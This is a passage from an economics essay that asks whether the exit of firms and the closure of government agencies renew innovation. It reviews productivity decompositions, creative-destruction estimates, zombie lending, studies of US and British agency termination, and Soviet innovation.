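| A firm at random | 7 | 5.67 (expected) |
| The worst firm | 2 | 5.33 |
| A firm at random | 2 | 4 (expected) |

Random exit leaves an industry better off than no exit when entrants are good, because a newcomer at 7 beats the typical ageing firm at 5, but worse off when entrants are poor. A high exit rate therefore doesn't show renewal unless we also know which firms exit and which enter.

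An entrant needs a quality of only 4 to keep the average at 6 if the worst firm exits, but 12 if the best firm exits, perhaps because a conglomerate buys it and closes its research department. The difference matters because mergers and acquisitions were about ten times as common as bankruptcies in the data of Daepp and colleagues.

Even if the worst firm exits in every period, an industry keeps improving only if each entrant is better than the last. Suppose every entrant arrives with a quality of 7. The average stays at 7 for a second period, then falls to 6 and remains there, with the three firms at 7, 6 and 5. Exit now offsets the decay, but the industry has stopped improving. Exit doesn't ensure that entrants get better. That depends on where they get their ideas, which may be a university or the research department of the firm they are about to displace.

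### Entry, exit and productivity

Economists do a similar calculation with real factories. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, define an industry's productivity P as the average productivity p of its plants, weighted by each plant's share s of the industry's output. They then split the change in P into five sums:

ΔP = Σ_C s₀Δp + Σ_C (p₀ − P₀)Δs + Σ_C ΔpΔs + Σ_N s₁(p₁ − P₀) − Σ_X s₀(p₀ − P₀)

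C stands for continuing plants, N for new ones and X for those that closed, while 0 and 1 mark the start and end of the period. Between 1977 and 1987 the productivity of US manufacturing, measured against labour, capital and materials together, grew by 10.24 percent. The growth divided up as follows:

| Part of the formula | What makes it positive | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Σ_C s₀Δp | Continuing plants improve | 48% |
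| Σ_C (p₀ − P₀)Δs | Plants that were already above average gain market share | −8% |
| Σ_C ΔpΔs | Plants that improve also gain market share | 34% |
| The sums over N and X | New plants beat the industry's old average, and below-average plants close | 26% |

About a quarter of productivity growth came from plants opening and closing. A variant of the formula that is less sensitive to measurement errors gives a similar figure, 25 percent. Foster and colleagues cite several studies which found that low productivity predicts closure even after adjusting for a plant's size and age. That is good evidence that markets remove weak producers, but it doesn't show whether those producers were short of new ideas.

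The formula overstates what entrants contribute because it compares new plants at the end of the period with the industry's average at the start. In a growing industry, almost any late entrant will therefore seem to raise productivity. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, imagine an industry of identical firms whose productivity grows at the same rate γ. If identical newcomers replace some of them, the industry grows no faster than before, but the formula still attributes to the newcomers growth equal to their market share multiplied by γ. Melitz and Polanec propose comparing entrants with the survivors in the same year. In Slovenian manufacturing, where productivity grew by 40 to 50 percent between 1995 and 2000, the biases in measuring entry and exit were as large as 10 percentage points of growth.

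The correction matters for the American figures too. Foster and colleagues report that by 1987 the new plants were slightly less productive than plants open since 1977. By Melitz and Polanec's standard, the new plants therefore lowered average productivity slightly, and the gain came from the closures. Much the same happened in the three-firm industry when the entrant's productivity was 7.

These figures also count plants rather than firms, so an old steel company that closes one mill and opens another adds to both entry and exit even though the company survives. Some of that quarter is therefore adaptation by existing firms.

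The size of the contribution also depends on which years are measured and how many. Plants that had opened within the past year had about 1 percent of employment, while those that had opened within the past ten years had 26 percent. Over five-year periods, plant openings and closings accounted for 25 percent of growth in 1977–82, 14 percent in 1982–87 and 35 percent in 1987–92. The share was lowest when total growth was highest. The contribution in percentage points varied less, at roughly 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2.

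Countries differ far more than this. *Firm Entry and Exit and Aggregate Growth* (Asturias, Hur and colleagues, 2015) reports that the same method attributes 72 percent of Chinese manufacturing productivity growth between 1998 and 2007 to entry and exit. In the paper's own data for Chile and South Korea, the share was between 37 and 58 percent when the economy grew quickly, and below 25 percent on average when it grew slowly. Fast-growing countries can often catch up by adopting methods that already exist elsewhere. Turnover may help a great deal with this, but adopting existing methods is different from inventing new ones.

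At the frontier, entry can even lower productivity for a while. Cunningham, Pabilonia and colleagues (2022) found that higher entry into US manufacturing industries was associated with wider productivity gaps between producers and slower productivity growth, especially in high-tech industries. Plausibly, new firms were experimenting and many of the experiments failed. If so, measured productivity would decline while the most innovation was under way.

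(Price's equation has found a use here as well. Holm (2014), in *The significance of structural transformation in productivity growth*, uses it to correct a possible bias in decompositions that ignore shifts between parts of the economy.)

### How much of growth is creative destruction?

The decompositions show where productivity rose but not whose innovation raised it. Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2019), in *How Destructive is Innovation?*, estimated this for private nonfarm businesses in the United States from 1983 to 2013. They concluded that most growth came from incumbents, mainly through improvements to their own products, and that creative destruction accounted for about a quarter.

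No database records which innovations displaced which products across a whole economy, so Garcia-Macia and colleagues used changes in employment to infer how common displacement was. Suppose a bakery improves its own loaf, sells a few more and hires an assistant. If it instead makes a better version of its neighbour's loaf and takes all the neighbour's customers, it may double its staff while the neighbour lays everyone off. Improvements to a firm's own products should therefore cause many small changes in employment, and creative destruction should cause fewer, larger ones.

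In their model, the number of workers making a product is proportional to q^(σ−1), where q is the product's quality and σ measures how readily customers switch between products. They set σ at 4. The average improvement in the first decade was 7.5 percent, and 1.075³ is about 1.24, so a firm that improves its product needs about 24 percent more workers, before allowing for what its rivals do. A firm that takes over another firm's product gains that product's entire workforce. The researchers then looked for the mix of innovation that best matched actual job data, including employment at firms less than five years old, which they counted as entrants. About a third of new jobs came from firms that grew less than threefold in five years, which is too many small changes for creative destruction to be the main source of growth.

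Their estimates of each source's share of productivity growth, in percent, are:

| | 1983–1993 | 1993–2003 | 2003–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents improving their own products | 59.1 | 63.5 | 72.7 |
| Incumbents displacing others' products | 8.4 | 13.6 | 6.6 |
| Entrants displacing others' products | 19.1 | 14.4 | 16.1 |
| Entirely new products, all from entrants | 13.4 | 8.6 | 4.6 |

Creative destruction is the sum of the two middle rows. It can happen without a firm exiting, because a large company can lose a product to a rival and keep selling its others. Other incumbents also did some of the displacing. Entrants contributed about a third of growth in the first decade and a fifth in the last.

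These estimates are less certain than they look. Using changes in productivity instead of changes in employment to infer the flows raises creative destruction's share for 2003–2013 from 23 to 49 percent. Using one-year instead of five-year changes in employment lowers it to 11 percent. The model assumes that all shifts in employment between firms in an industry result from innovation, so it overstates creative destruction if firms also shrink for other reasons, such as an owner's death. It may understate entrants' contribution, because a young firm with an excellent product can take more than five years to find its customers. The model also counts anything that raised productivity as innovation, including a shop opening a better branch.

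Even with this uncertainty, the results are hard to reconcile with the view that old organisations mostly live off past successes. In the version with one-year changes, firms more than 15 years old produced 51 percent of productivity growth, and brand-new firms produced 9 percent. Old firms also employ most workers, so these figures do not mean that they innovate more per worker. The figures also do not show how much old firms would have innovated without the threat of losing their customers. Garcia-Macia and colleagues say their accounting cannot settle this. If an incumbent improves its product because it fears an entrant, the improvement is counted in the incumbents' total, even though the entrant caused it.

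Entrants seem to matter most while a technology is changing quickly. In information and communications technology, creative destruction accounted for 17 percent of growth in 1983–1993, 36 percent in the boom decade that followed, and about 15 percent after that. This fits Crouzet and colleagues' finding that old firms fall behind when new technology requires a different way of working.

### A century of large companies

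*Superstar Firms Through the Generations* (Ma, Pugsley and colleagues, 2025) traces the origins of the largest American companies in 1917, 1955 and 2018. In manufacturing and mining, companies that began between about 1880 and 1920 dominated all three lists. The median age of the largest firms was 30 in 1917, 57 in 1955 and 98 in 2018.

Only 21 percent of the 388 largest industrial companies of 1955 were still on the list in 2018. Companies on the 2018 list had bought another 21 percent, and foreign firms had bought a further 22 percent. Many of the companies that took their places were just as old. Of the 388 largest in 2018, 137 dated from 1880 to 1920, and only 50 of those had been among the largest in 1955. The others, including Xerox, Nucor and Harley-Davidson, rose to the top late.

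Old firms thus replaced other old firms, which fits Hirschman's view that decline strikes at random better than the view that firms decay steadily with age. Ma and colleagues attribute one generation's long dominance to new technology that favoured large-scale production and to the know-how that early adopters built up. Retail and wholesale had no such generation. Only nine of the 50 largest companies in those sectors in the mid-1950s were among the 50 largest in 2018, and the researchers suggest that rivals may find a shop easier to imitate than a factory.

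The lists rank companies by sales or assets, so they track size rather than invention. They also start after the great wave of new firms had entered. Ma and colleagues point out that results for the early twentieth century might differ from those of Garcia-Macia and colleagues, because the firms that later became dominant incumbents were still young then.

### When failing firms survive

Japan offers something close to an experiment in keeping failing firms from closing. After share and land prices collapsed in the early 1990s, many Japanese firms could no longer repay their loans. Their banks often kept lending to them because admitting the losses would have exposed the banks' own weakness. *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap, 2008) calls such borrowers zombies and identifies them by interest payments so low that they implied a subsidy.

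Industries with more zombie firms created and destroyed fewer jobs and had lower productivity. Healthy firms in those industries also invested and hired less. Zombies have these effects because they keep employing workers and selling products, which raises the wages other firms must offer and lowers the prices they can charge. Healthy firms earn less as a result, and potential entrants may stay out.

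Adalet McGowan, Andrews and Millot (2017), in *The Walking Dead?*, looked for the same pattern across the mostly rich countries of the OECD. They counted a firm as a zombie if it was at least ten years old and its profits had not covered its interest payments for three years in a row. In industries where zombies held more of the capital, the typical healthy firm invested less and added fewer workers, and less capital moved to the more productive firms.

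Both studies face the problem that a slump can create zombie firms and hurt healthy firms at the same time. Schivardi, Sette and Tabellini argued in *Identifying the Real Effects of Zombie Lending* (2020) that the usual comparisons cannot separate the harm done by zombies from the harm done by the slump. Asturias and colleagues avoid this problem by using a model instead of data. When they lower the fixed cost of staying in business, total output grows for a time but average productivity falls, because less productive firms enter and survive. However, they assume much of this result, since they designed the model so that inefficient firms exit.

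This research supports the claim that exit makes room for more productive firms, but it doesn't show whether those firms are more inventive, because none of it counts inventions. The zombie firms are also examples of Friedman's exception, in which a failing private firm survives on a subsidy.

### Does more competition produce more innovation?

Competition also affects firms that never exit. Schumpeter saw that it can spur them to innovate or remove the reward for inventing. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, combined these ideas in a model and tested it on British listed companies from 1973 to 1994. They measured competition by how thin profit margins were, and innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Patenting rose with competition up to a point and then fell.

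The model depends on what a firm gains by innovating. Suppose a firm ahead of its rival earns 10 and a firm behind earns nothing. If the two are level, each earns 4 under mild competition but only 1 under fierce competition. Fiercer competition then raises what a level firm gains by pulling ahead, from 6 to 9, and lowers what a firm that is behind gains by catching up, from 4 to 1. Competition therefore encourages close rivals to innovate and discourages laggards.

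Competition also changes how many industries have close rivals and how many have a clear leader. Where competition is mild, laggards have good reason to catch up, and firms that are level have little reason to pull ahead quickly. Most industries therefore have close rivals, and more competition makes them innovate more. Where competition is fierce, one firm soon pulls ahead and the laggard has little reason to follow, so most industries have a clear leader and more competition reduces innovation.

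Later tests have supported the mechanism more than the curve. A 2009 study by Aghion and colleagues found that entry by foreign firms into British industries led incumbents near the technological frontier to innovate more, but not those far behind it. The economist Carreira cites it as evidence that new firms raise productivity by putting pressure on incumbents, as well as by being more productive themselves.

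The curve does not hold consistently across periods and countries. Correa (2012) re-examined the British data and found that more competition was associated with more innovation until the early 1980s, but had no clear relation to it afterwards. Hashmi (2013) found a mildly negative relation in the United States. Findings on Chinese imports also differ. Bloom, Draca and Van Reenen (2016) found that European firms more exposed to these imports patented more, whereas Autor and colleagues (2020) found that more exposed American firms patented less. How far behind the affected firms were might explain part of the difference, but this research does not show how much competition a given industry ought to have.

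### The decline in business dynamism

In the United States, the turnover of firms has been slowing for decades. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago summarises two papers on this by the economists Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates. The rate at which new firms enter has fallen steadily since 1980. Young firms make up a smaller share of the economy, and fewer jobs move between firms. The largest firms in each sector have taken a growing share of sales. Across the OECD, productivity has grown by about 3 percent a year at leading firms since 2002, and by less than 1 percent at lagging firms. The figures run to the 2010s.

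To find the cause, Akcigit and Ates built a model in which rivals in each industry can be close together or far apart, as in the work on the inverted U. They started it in conditions like those of 1980 and then varied corporate taxes, research subsidies, the cost of entry and the speed at which knowledge spreads from leaders to followers. The slower spread of knowledge explained more than 70 percent of most of the trends and at least half of each one. The other factors rarely explained more than 10 percent each. In the model, followers who cannot learn from the leader stop trying to catch up, and the leader innovates less when no rival is close behind.

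The model estimates only the relative contributions of the four causes it contains, so it does not rule out others, such as slower growth in the workforce. But it may explain why replacing failed firms can stop adding to innovation. If followers and entrants cannot learn what the leader knows, the new firms will be no better than the ones they replace, like the entrant of quality 2 in the three-firm industry.

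The estimates of Garcia-Macia and colleagues suggest that the decline has slowed productivity growth, which fell from 1.66 percent a year in 1983–1993 to 1.32 percent in 2003–2013. Incumbents' improvements to their own products contributed 0.98 points in the first decade and 0.96 in the second. Creative destruction and entirely new products each contributed 0.16 points less in the second decade. Entrants were never the main source of growth, but nearly all of the fall came from the kinds of innovation in which they take part. The later decade includes the financial crisis, which may account for some of the fall.

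Akcigit and Ates suspect that large firms' use of patents has slowed the spread of knowledge. The largest 1 percent of firms produced 35 percent of patents in 1980 and 60 percent by the 2010s. Their share of the patents bought from other firms rose from 30 to 65 percent. Big firms may produce a larger share of patents because they have become better at inventing, but some firms also buy a patent to shelve it, so that nobody can use the invention against them. Such a purchase takes a new idea out of use without any firm exiting, so it would not appear in a count of failed firms.

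## Do government agencies close, and do the worst ones close first?

Friedman thought he could count the vanished agencies on one hand, and many scholars of his time would have agreed. The economist Anthony Downs wrote in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967) that "the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die". *Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) quotes this line as the conventional wisdom. Downs reasoned that an agency survives by being useful to an influential group, and that these ties strengthen over time. Farmers, for instance, will lobby for an agency that has helped them for thirty years, even if it does so inefficiently.

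In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), the political scientist Herbert Kaufman compared the agencies inside US executive departments in 1923 with those of 1973 and found that 27 had disappeared. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) gives this as 27 out of 421, or 6 percent. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) reports that 15 percent of the 1923 agencies had disappeared, which implies a total of about 180. The larger total probably includes agencies created after 1923 that still existed in 1973. Kaufman knew of those agencies only because they had survived, so they could not have counted as deaths, and 15 percent is the better figure. It corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.3 percent a year.

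Even that figure is too low, because two snapshots fifty years apart miss any agency that opened and closed in between, such as one that lasted from 1934 to 1943. Boin and his co-authors traced 63 federal bodies created during Franklin Roosevelt's first term, between 1933 and 1936, and found that 54 percent lasted no more than 12 years. Only 16 still existed in 2007. Kaufman admitted that his selection leaned "heavily in favor of continuity". Most of his agencies also did the core work of the state, which governments rarely give up.

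### How often agencies close

David Lewis filled the gap by following agencies from their creation. He used the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory with an appendix of abolished agencies, and found 426 that the government had created since 1946. By the end of 1997, 251 of them had ended. That is 59 percent, although the paper prints 62 percent. (Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*, a short summary of the paper, has the correct figure.)

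His data contain 6,550 agency-years, where one agency existing for one year counts as one. With 251 closures, the closure rate was about 3.8 percent a year. If that rate stayed constant, only about one agency in seven would last fifty years, whereas 85 percent of Kaufman's did.

Other groups of agencies fall between these extremes. Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016), in *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, followed 142 independent agencies, which sit outside the cabinet departments and have some protection from the president. The same division gives these rates for each group:

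| Agencies | Period | Share that ended | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| In US executive departments in 1923 | 1923–1973 | 15% | 0.3% |
| US independent agencies | 1933–2011 | 52% | 1.5% |
| New Deal bodies | 1933–2007 | 75% | 2.5% |
| US agencies created since 1946 | 1946–1997 | 59% | 3.8% |

Daepp and colleagues estimate that roughly 7 percent of listed companies disappear each year. On these figures, American companies disappear about twice as often as American agencies, a much smaller gap than Friedman suggested.

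However, neither rate measures failure. Only about 0.6 percent of the listed companies went bankrupt or into liquidation each year, though some of the deaths without a clear cause may also have been failures. Lewis counted an agency as dead if the government eliminated it along with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. In the second case, much of the staff and work could carry on elsewhere. For example, when Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to do the commission's remaining work. Lewis writes that such a transfer is the usual outcome.

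Researchers disagree about what counts as the end of an agency. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Organizational Demography*, describe two approaches. Scholars who study political control tend to count any significant restructuring as an ending, sometimes including a change of name. Others count the Tennessee Valley Authority as one continuous organisation, although it began with flood control, soil erosion and hydroelectric power and had become a nuclear power company fifty years later. An agency that adapts can therefore be recorded as surviving in one dataset and as being replaced by a new agency in another. Across the studies that Kuipers and colleagues reviewed, 54 percent of public bodies ended during the period covered, or about 1.5 percent a year.

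Glor (2013), in *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?*, assembled 33 studies of how often organisations disappear. She expected private firms to have the highest rate, but the US federal government did. However, she excluded groups with unusually high death rates, such as new worker-owned cooperatives, and the private groups she kept had rates below 1 percent a year. Listed companies disappear far more often than that, so her ranking probably reflects which studies happened to exist.

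Lewis's count leaves out research and educational bodies, including the National Institute of Mental Health and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a gap that matters more for innovation. His 3.8 percent figure therefore covers only regulators, administrators and service providers, and governments may treat their laboratories differently.

### Why the risk rises and then falls

If Downs was right, an agency should be most likely to close just after its creation and become safer every year. Carpenter and Lewis proposed instead that the risk starts low, rises for some years and then falls, because politicians need time to learn what kind of agency they have created.

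In their model, a politician does not know how often a new agency will bungle its work or defy her wishes. She knows only how often an average agency does. Each failure or act of defiance costs her something, and she hears about them rarely, usually through a scandal or a complaint. She keeps a running total of

S(t) = Z(t) − λt,

where Z(t) is what the agency has cost her by age *t* and λ is what an average agency costs per year. She closes the agency if S rises above a certain threshold. The threshold is higher than the cost of closing it, because closure is practically irreversible and another year might show that the agency was only unlucky.

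Suppose an average agency has one scandal every ten years, so each scandal adds 1 to an agency's total and each year subtracts 0.1, and the threshold is 2.5. An agency with three scandals in its first four years has a total of 3 − 0.4 = 2.6, so she closes it. An agency that has gone twenty years without a scandal has a total of −2 and would need five in quick succession to reach the threshold. Hardly any agency can reach it in its first months. After a few years the worst ones do, and those that remain have mostly built up a good record. Some never reach the threshold and are never closed.

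Carpenter and Lewis tested this prediction on a cleaned version of Lewis's data, with 398 agencies, of which 227 had ended. An agency's risk of ending rose with age and then fell, as predicted. The timing of the peak is less certain, at about five years in their simplest estimate and twelve in their preferred one. The rise and fall remained when they allowed for changes in the party in power, which could have produced a similar pattern if an agency's founders tend to lose office after a few years.

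In the model, politicians close the agencies that go wrong most often. That looks encouraging for selection, but the model doesn't distinguish disobedient agencies from incompetent ones. It also gives agencies no credit for doing better than the law requires, on the grounds that newspapers almost never report administrative successes. An agency is therefore safest when it stays out of the news. One that tries nothing new can do so for decades, while one that experiments will eventually fail publicly. Closing agencies on this basis would remove those prone to scandal and might make the survivors more timid.

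The model also predicts that closures soon follow visible failures, which Carpenter and Lewis did not test. Some closures do fit this prediction. In 1989, for example, Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board after many of the savings institutions it regulated had collapsed, and divided its duties among other bodies. But a rise and fall in the hazard rate cannot show how typical such cases are.

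Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to be closed when the government had a larger deficit. Closing an agency costs money at first, for severance pay, moving its work elsewhere and winning over its supporters. The result weakened when they accounted for how many new agencies the government created in the same year, since a government with money to spend may merge old agencies into bigger ones. If the result holds, a shortage of money can keep an agency open because nobody wants to pay for closing it, whereas a firm is in most danger when its money runs out.

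### Politics or performance?

Lewis found that politics had a large effect on whether agencies survived. An agency's risk of closing at any given time was about 67 percent higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when it was created. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress, and it more than tripled when control of the whole government passed from one party to the other. Agencies created by law were about half as likely to close as those created by executive order.

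Performance could still affect which agencies close, because an incoming party might look for the worst of its opponents' agencies. But the parties often disagree about how to respond to evidence of failure. In 1950 and 1951, congressional investigations found that outsiders had influenced the loans of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a government lender. Both parties accepted this finding, but the Democrats wanted to put the agency under a single administrator, while the Republicans, who blamed the Democratic national chairman, wanted to abolish it.

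An agency can also get into trouble for doing its job. The Bureau of Agricultural Economics had annoyed members of Congress with its forecasts of cotton prices, and southern conservatives with a survey that touched on race in a Mississippi community. Eisenhower's agriculture secretary closed it and gave its functions to two other agencies. It is hard to tell from this case whether the bureau's research was good, but the complaints Lewis lists were mostly about its conclusions.

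The Bureau of Mines shows that an agency's survival can depend only loosely on its usefulness. The New Deal study by Boin and colleagues recounts that the bureau was created to make mining safer. In 1973 the government set up a second agency with the same mission, but the bureau lasted another 22 years. Then a new Republican majority in Congress refused to fund it, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs within three months. The Republicans had also promised to close the Geological Survey, but it survived.

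Party politics does not easily explain why New Deal agencies ended. Of those that did, 83 percent ended while the Democrats, who had created them, held both the presidency and Congress. Many had been set up for an emergency that then passed. Ending an agency because its work is finished is sensible, but it does not replace a bad agency with a better one.

Testing whether the worst agencies close first requires a measure of how well each one was doing before anyone decided whether to close it. British executive agencies each carry out a particular government service, such as issuing driving licences, under their own chief executive. Ministers set them annual performance targets, which provide such a measure. James and colleagues (2015), in *The Politics of Agency Death*, studied how long these agencies survived between 1989 and 2012.

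Agencies that did worse against their targets were no more likely to close. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that received a lot of media attention. The replacements performed no better than the agencies they replaced.

The last finding is the strongest evidence against the idea that closing agencies renews government. In the three-firm industry, removing a firm at random and adding one of average quality would leave the average at 5, the same as if no firm had left. The British agencies seem to have been close to that situation, and there was also the cost of reorganising them.

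The targets are an imperfect measure. An agency that issues licences on time can meet all of them without ever improving the licence, so they are weak evidence about innovation. Ministers may also have set easier targets for struggling agencies, which would hide some of the difference between good and bad ones. A minister can have a legitimate reason to close an agency that meets every target, if voters no longer want what it does. But only a large error in the targets could conceal a strong tendency to close the worst performers, and the same error would have to explain why the replacements did not improve.

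James and colleagues found that agencies which depended less on the government's budget were somewhat protected from closure. This partly resembles a market, since an agency funded by fees can keep going as long as people pay them. The resemblance is weak when customers can't get the service elsewhere, as with driving licences.

### Does it help an agency to adapt?

Weak selection would matter less if fear of closure made agencies improve, as Schumpeter thought fear of new competitors disciplined firms. Downs believed agencies could survive by taking on new functions early enough.

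Boin and colleagues tested whether changing an agency's mission affected its survival, using the 142 independent agencies. From each year's *Government Manual*, they recorded every purpose that an agency added to its mission statement or removed from it. Forty-two agencies never changed their missions, and 13 changed them at least 20 times. Overall, changing the mission made no clear difference to survival.

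Agencies that changed their missions a year before Congress passed a law affecting them were more than seven times as likely to end as other agencies, and those that changed them two years before were about four times as likely. Agencies that changed their missions in the two years after the law had a lower risk than the rest. Boin and colleagues suggest that a change nobody has asked for attracts political attention and makes the agency look as if it has problems.

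The trouble could also have come before the change in mission. Leaders who hear that Congress is unhappy may rewrite their agency's mission to try to save it, and fail. The study has no measure of performance or political support that could separate the two explanations. The early changes were also rare, occurring in about 1 percent of agency-years, or roughly 50 in all, so the exact multiples deserve little weight. A mission statement may also be a poor guide to what an agency does.

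Still, these results show little sign that agencies are rewarded for initiative. A bakery that starts selling rye before its customers ask for it may gain a head start, but an agency that offers a new service unasked gets no extra revenue if it is right, and it may have exceeded its legal authority. There is a good democratic reason for this, since most people would not want agencies to choose their own missions. As a result, though, public bodies may wait for instructions where a firm would experiment.

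Agencies do compete for money and political support. Organisational ecologists argue that any environment can sustain only so many organisations of one kind, and that beyond this number each newcomer puts the others at risk. *Explaining the survival of public organizations* (van Witteloostuijn, Boin and colleagues, 2018) applied this theory to the same 142 agencies and found that the number of agencies helped to explain how long they survived. But the theory does not predict which agencies will close, so a crowded government may close more agencies without closing worse ones.

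### The closures of 2025

In 2025 Donald Trump's second administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development, which had handled most American foreign aid since 1961, and moved its remaining programmes to the State Department. The administration also cut staff at many agencies that stayed open, which counts as staff turnover or shrinkage rather than closure.

The aid agency's end fits Lewis's pattern closely. Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress when John F. Kennedy created it, and Republicans held all three in 2025. Yet the agency had already survived Republican control of all three under George W. Bush and in Trump's first term, so a change of party was not enough to end it. To find out whether the closures and cuts fell on the weaker agencies, one would have to compare how the affected and spared agencies had performed beforehand, as James and colleagues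 did for Britain, not just count the jobs cut or dollars saved.

Friedman's premise is therefore wrong about how often agencies end but may be right about why it matters. In manufacturing, low productivity makes a plant more likely to close. In the British study, the nearest equivalent for government, a new minister was a greater risk to an agency's survival than a missed target.

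## Which innovated more when public and private bodies did comparable work?

Finding out whether agencies or firms innovate more takes a direct comparison, because how often they close does not show it. The economist Harold Demsetz gave the usual rule for such comparisons in *Information and Efficiency* (1969). Kenneth Arrow had argued in 1962 that free markets invest too little in invention, because research is risky and rivals can copy the results. Demsetz objected that Arrow was comparing real markets with an ideal. He wrote that the choice that matters is "between alternative real institutional arrangements", all of which have faults.

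The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) quotes Harold Demsetz's names for three mistakes people make when they compare a real institution with an ideal one. In the "grass is always greener" fallacy, they see a market doing badly and assume that a government would do better. In the "free lunch" fallacy, they treat a cost as waste even though every real arrangement would incur it. In the "people could be different" fallacy, they recommend something that would work only if people behaved better than they do. Each mistake can favour either side. A public agency's cost overrun, for example, counts against public ownership only if a real company would have done the same job for less.

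Fair comparisons are scarce because public and private bodies rarely do the same job. Suppose a council runs a bakery that must supply the school and the prison at a fixed price, while a private bakery across town picks its customers. If the private bakery invents more kinds of bread, its customers may be the reason, not its private ownership. Each sector also relies on the other's work. Private contractors build rockets for public agencies, and private laboratories start from publicly funded data. Patent counts can also be an unfair measure, since a firm may patent a discovery that a public laboratory would publish for anyone to use.

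If one side does clearly better, the difference could have several causes. Private owners may care more about results. Rivals may be competing for the firm's customers, or the firm may fear bankruptcy. The two sides may also have different rules on who pays for overruns and who keeps savings, or different intellectual property rights, which stop others from using an invention freely. The argument that markets renew innovation through exit holds only if exit, or the fear of it, explains much of the difference.

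### Socialist and capitalist economies

The largest comparison is between capitalist and socialist economies. In *Innovation and Dynamism* (2010), the Hungarian economist János Kornai concluded that capitalism had introduced every revolutionary new product for civilians, and that socialism had at most introduced new military ones.

Kornai's claim that every revolutionary product came from a capitalist country is too strong. In 1954 the Soviet Union connected a nuclear power station at Obninsk to the public grid, before any Western country had done so. Any list of revolutionary products also depends on its compiler's judgment. A bigger problem is that governments in capitalist countries also fund innovation. The internet grew out of a network that the US Defense Department paid for, but it counts as a capitalist innovation on such a list. Kornai's comparison is between economies with and without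 many private firms, so it cannot show how much of the difference came from the firms themselves.

Other evidence supports a weaker version of his claim. In *The Implementation and Integration of Innovations in Soviet-Type Economies*, Schroeder (1989) reports that output per worker in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe was about 56 percent of the level in the main Western economies in 1960 and about half in 1987. Output per worker is a rough measure of technology, but these countries did not lack investment or education, and the Soviet Union spent a large share of its output on research. Soviet innovations typically took more than twice as long as Western ones to go from discovery to use. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published the article, though Schroeder notes that Soviet and East European scholars had begun to make many of the same complaints.

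Much of the trouble came after invention, when Soviet research institutes struggled to persuade existing factories to adopt their inventions, as Macroresilience's *Invention Is Not The Same As Innovation* (2013) points out. The institutes answered to ministries and had little contact with the factories. A ministry usually chose a manufacturer only after the design was finished, so nobody who would have to make the product had commented on it. Some design offices earned bonuses based on the number of designs they produced, and many of their designs were trivial.

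Factory managers had good reasons to refuse. Their bonuses depended on meeting output targets, and missing a target even slightly cost them a great deal. If a factory did better than planned, the planners raised its next target, a practice economists call the ratchet.

Suppose a Soviet bakery has to bake 30,000 loaves a month and can bake 1,000 a day. A new oven would raise this to 1,200 a day, but installing it would stop baking for six days. In the remaining 24 days the bakery could bake at most 28,800 loaves, so the manager would lose that month's bonus. The next month it could bake 36,000, but the planners would make that the new target, leaving the manager with a harder job. A private baker who installed the same oven would lose 6,000 loaves, make them up within 30 days at 200 extra loaves a day, and keep the gains after that.

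Schroeder writes that Soviet managers received only a small extra bonus for exceeding the target, whereas Macroresilience cites the economist Joseph Berliner's estimate that a coal-mine director could earn up to 150 percent of his base salary for exceeding it by 5 percent. The rules may have varied between industries and over time. Either way, managers could earn plenty of money for output, so they did not lack incentives as such.

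Soviet factories had nothing to fear from falling behind. The planners found buyers for obsolete goods, and if a factory made losses for years, the banks and the ministry paid its bills or wrote off its debts. Bankruptcy was legal but posed no threat. Berliner, who wrote *The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry*, thought Adam Smith might have called competition an invisible foot as well as an invisible hand. In a passage quoted in *Adam Smith's Invisible Foot*, published by The Scholar's Stage, he wrote that one effect of competition is to "jolt conservative enterprises into the adoption of new technology". A private baker who doesn't want a new oven may have to buy one after a neighbouring baker does.

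Of these comparisons, this one best supports the exit argument, but it is far from proof because almost everything else differed too. Planners set prices, so managers could not tell whether a new product was worth making. Soviet inventors received a fee with a low cap and no exclusive right to their inventions. Factories could not count on getting unusual materials. Any of these would have discouraged innovation even if factories had regularly gone bankrupt.

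Soviet weapons factories were an exception. They also belonged to the state and faced no threat of bankruptcy, yet they built rockets and aircraft that rivalled American ones. Unlike civilian factories, they had a foreign competitor and a customer that could reject bad work. They also had first call on the best engineers and materials, so comparing them with civilian factories does not isolate the effect of competition. The comparison does suggest that state-owned organisations can innovate without any risk of going out of business if they have a strong rival and enough resources.

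Soviet reforms do little to separate the causes. Soviet leaders reorganised the system in 1965, 1968, 1973 and 1979, partly to speed up innovation, and revised managers' incentives along the way. Schroeder judges that none of this made a significant difference. The reforms kept innovation under central management, so they mainly show that adjusting bonuses was not enough.

Hungarian companies also did not become inventive as soon as planning ended. *Will Restructuring Hungarian Companies Innovate* applied Berliner's ideas to a survey of 325 of them. Managers had noticed that business was more uncertain and had adopted more aggressive strategies. But only about a third of their new products were new to the Hungarian or the world market, and the rest were imitations. About a third of the companies reported any improvement in their technology, and only a quarter of those, or roughly one company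 in twelve overall, said the result was up to date. Imitation may have been the sensible choice for firms so far behind. The survey has no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the companies would have innovated under the old system.

### The human genome

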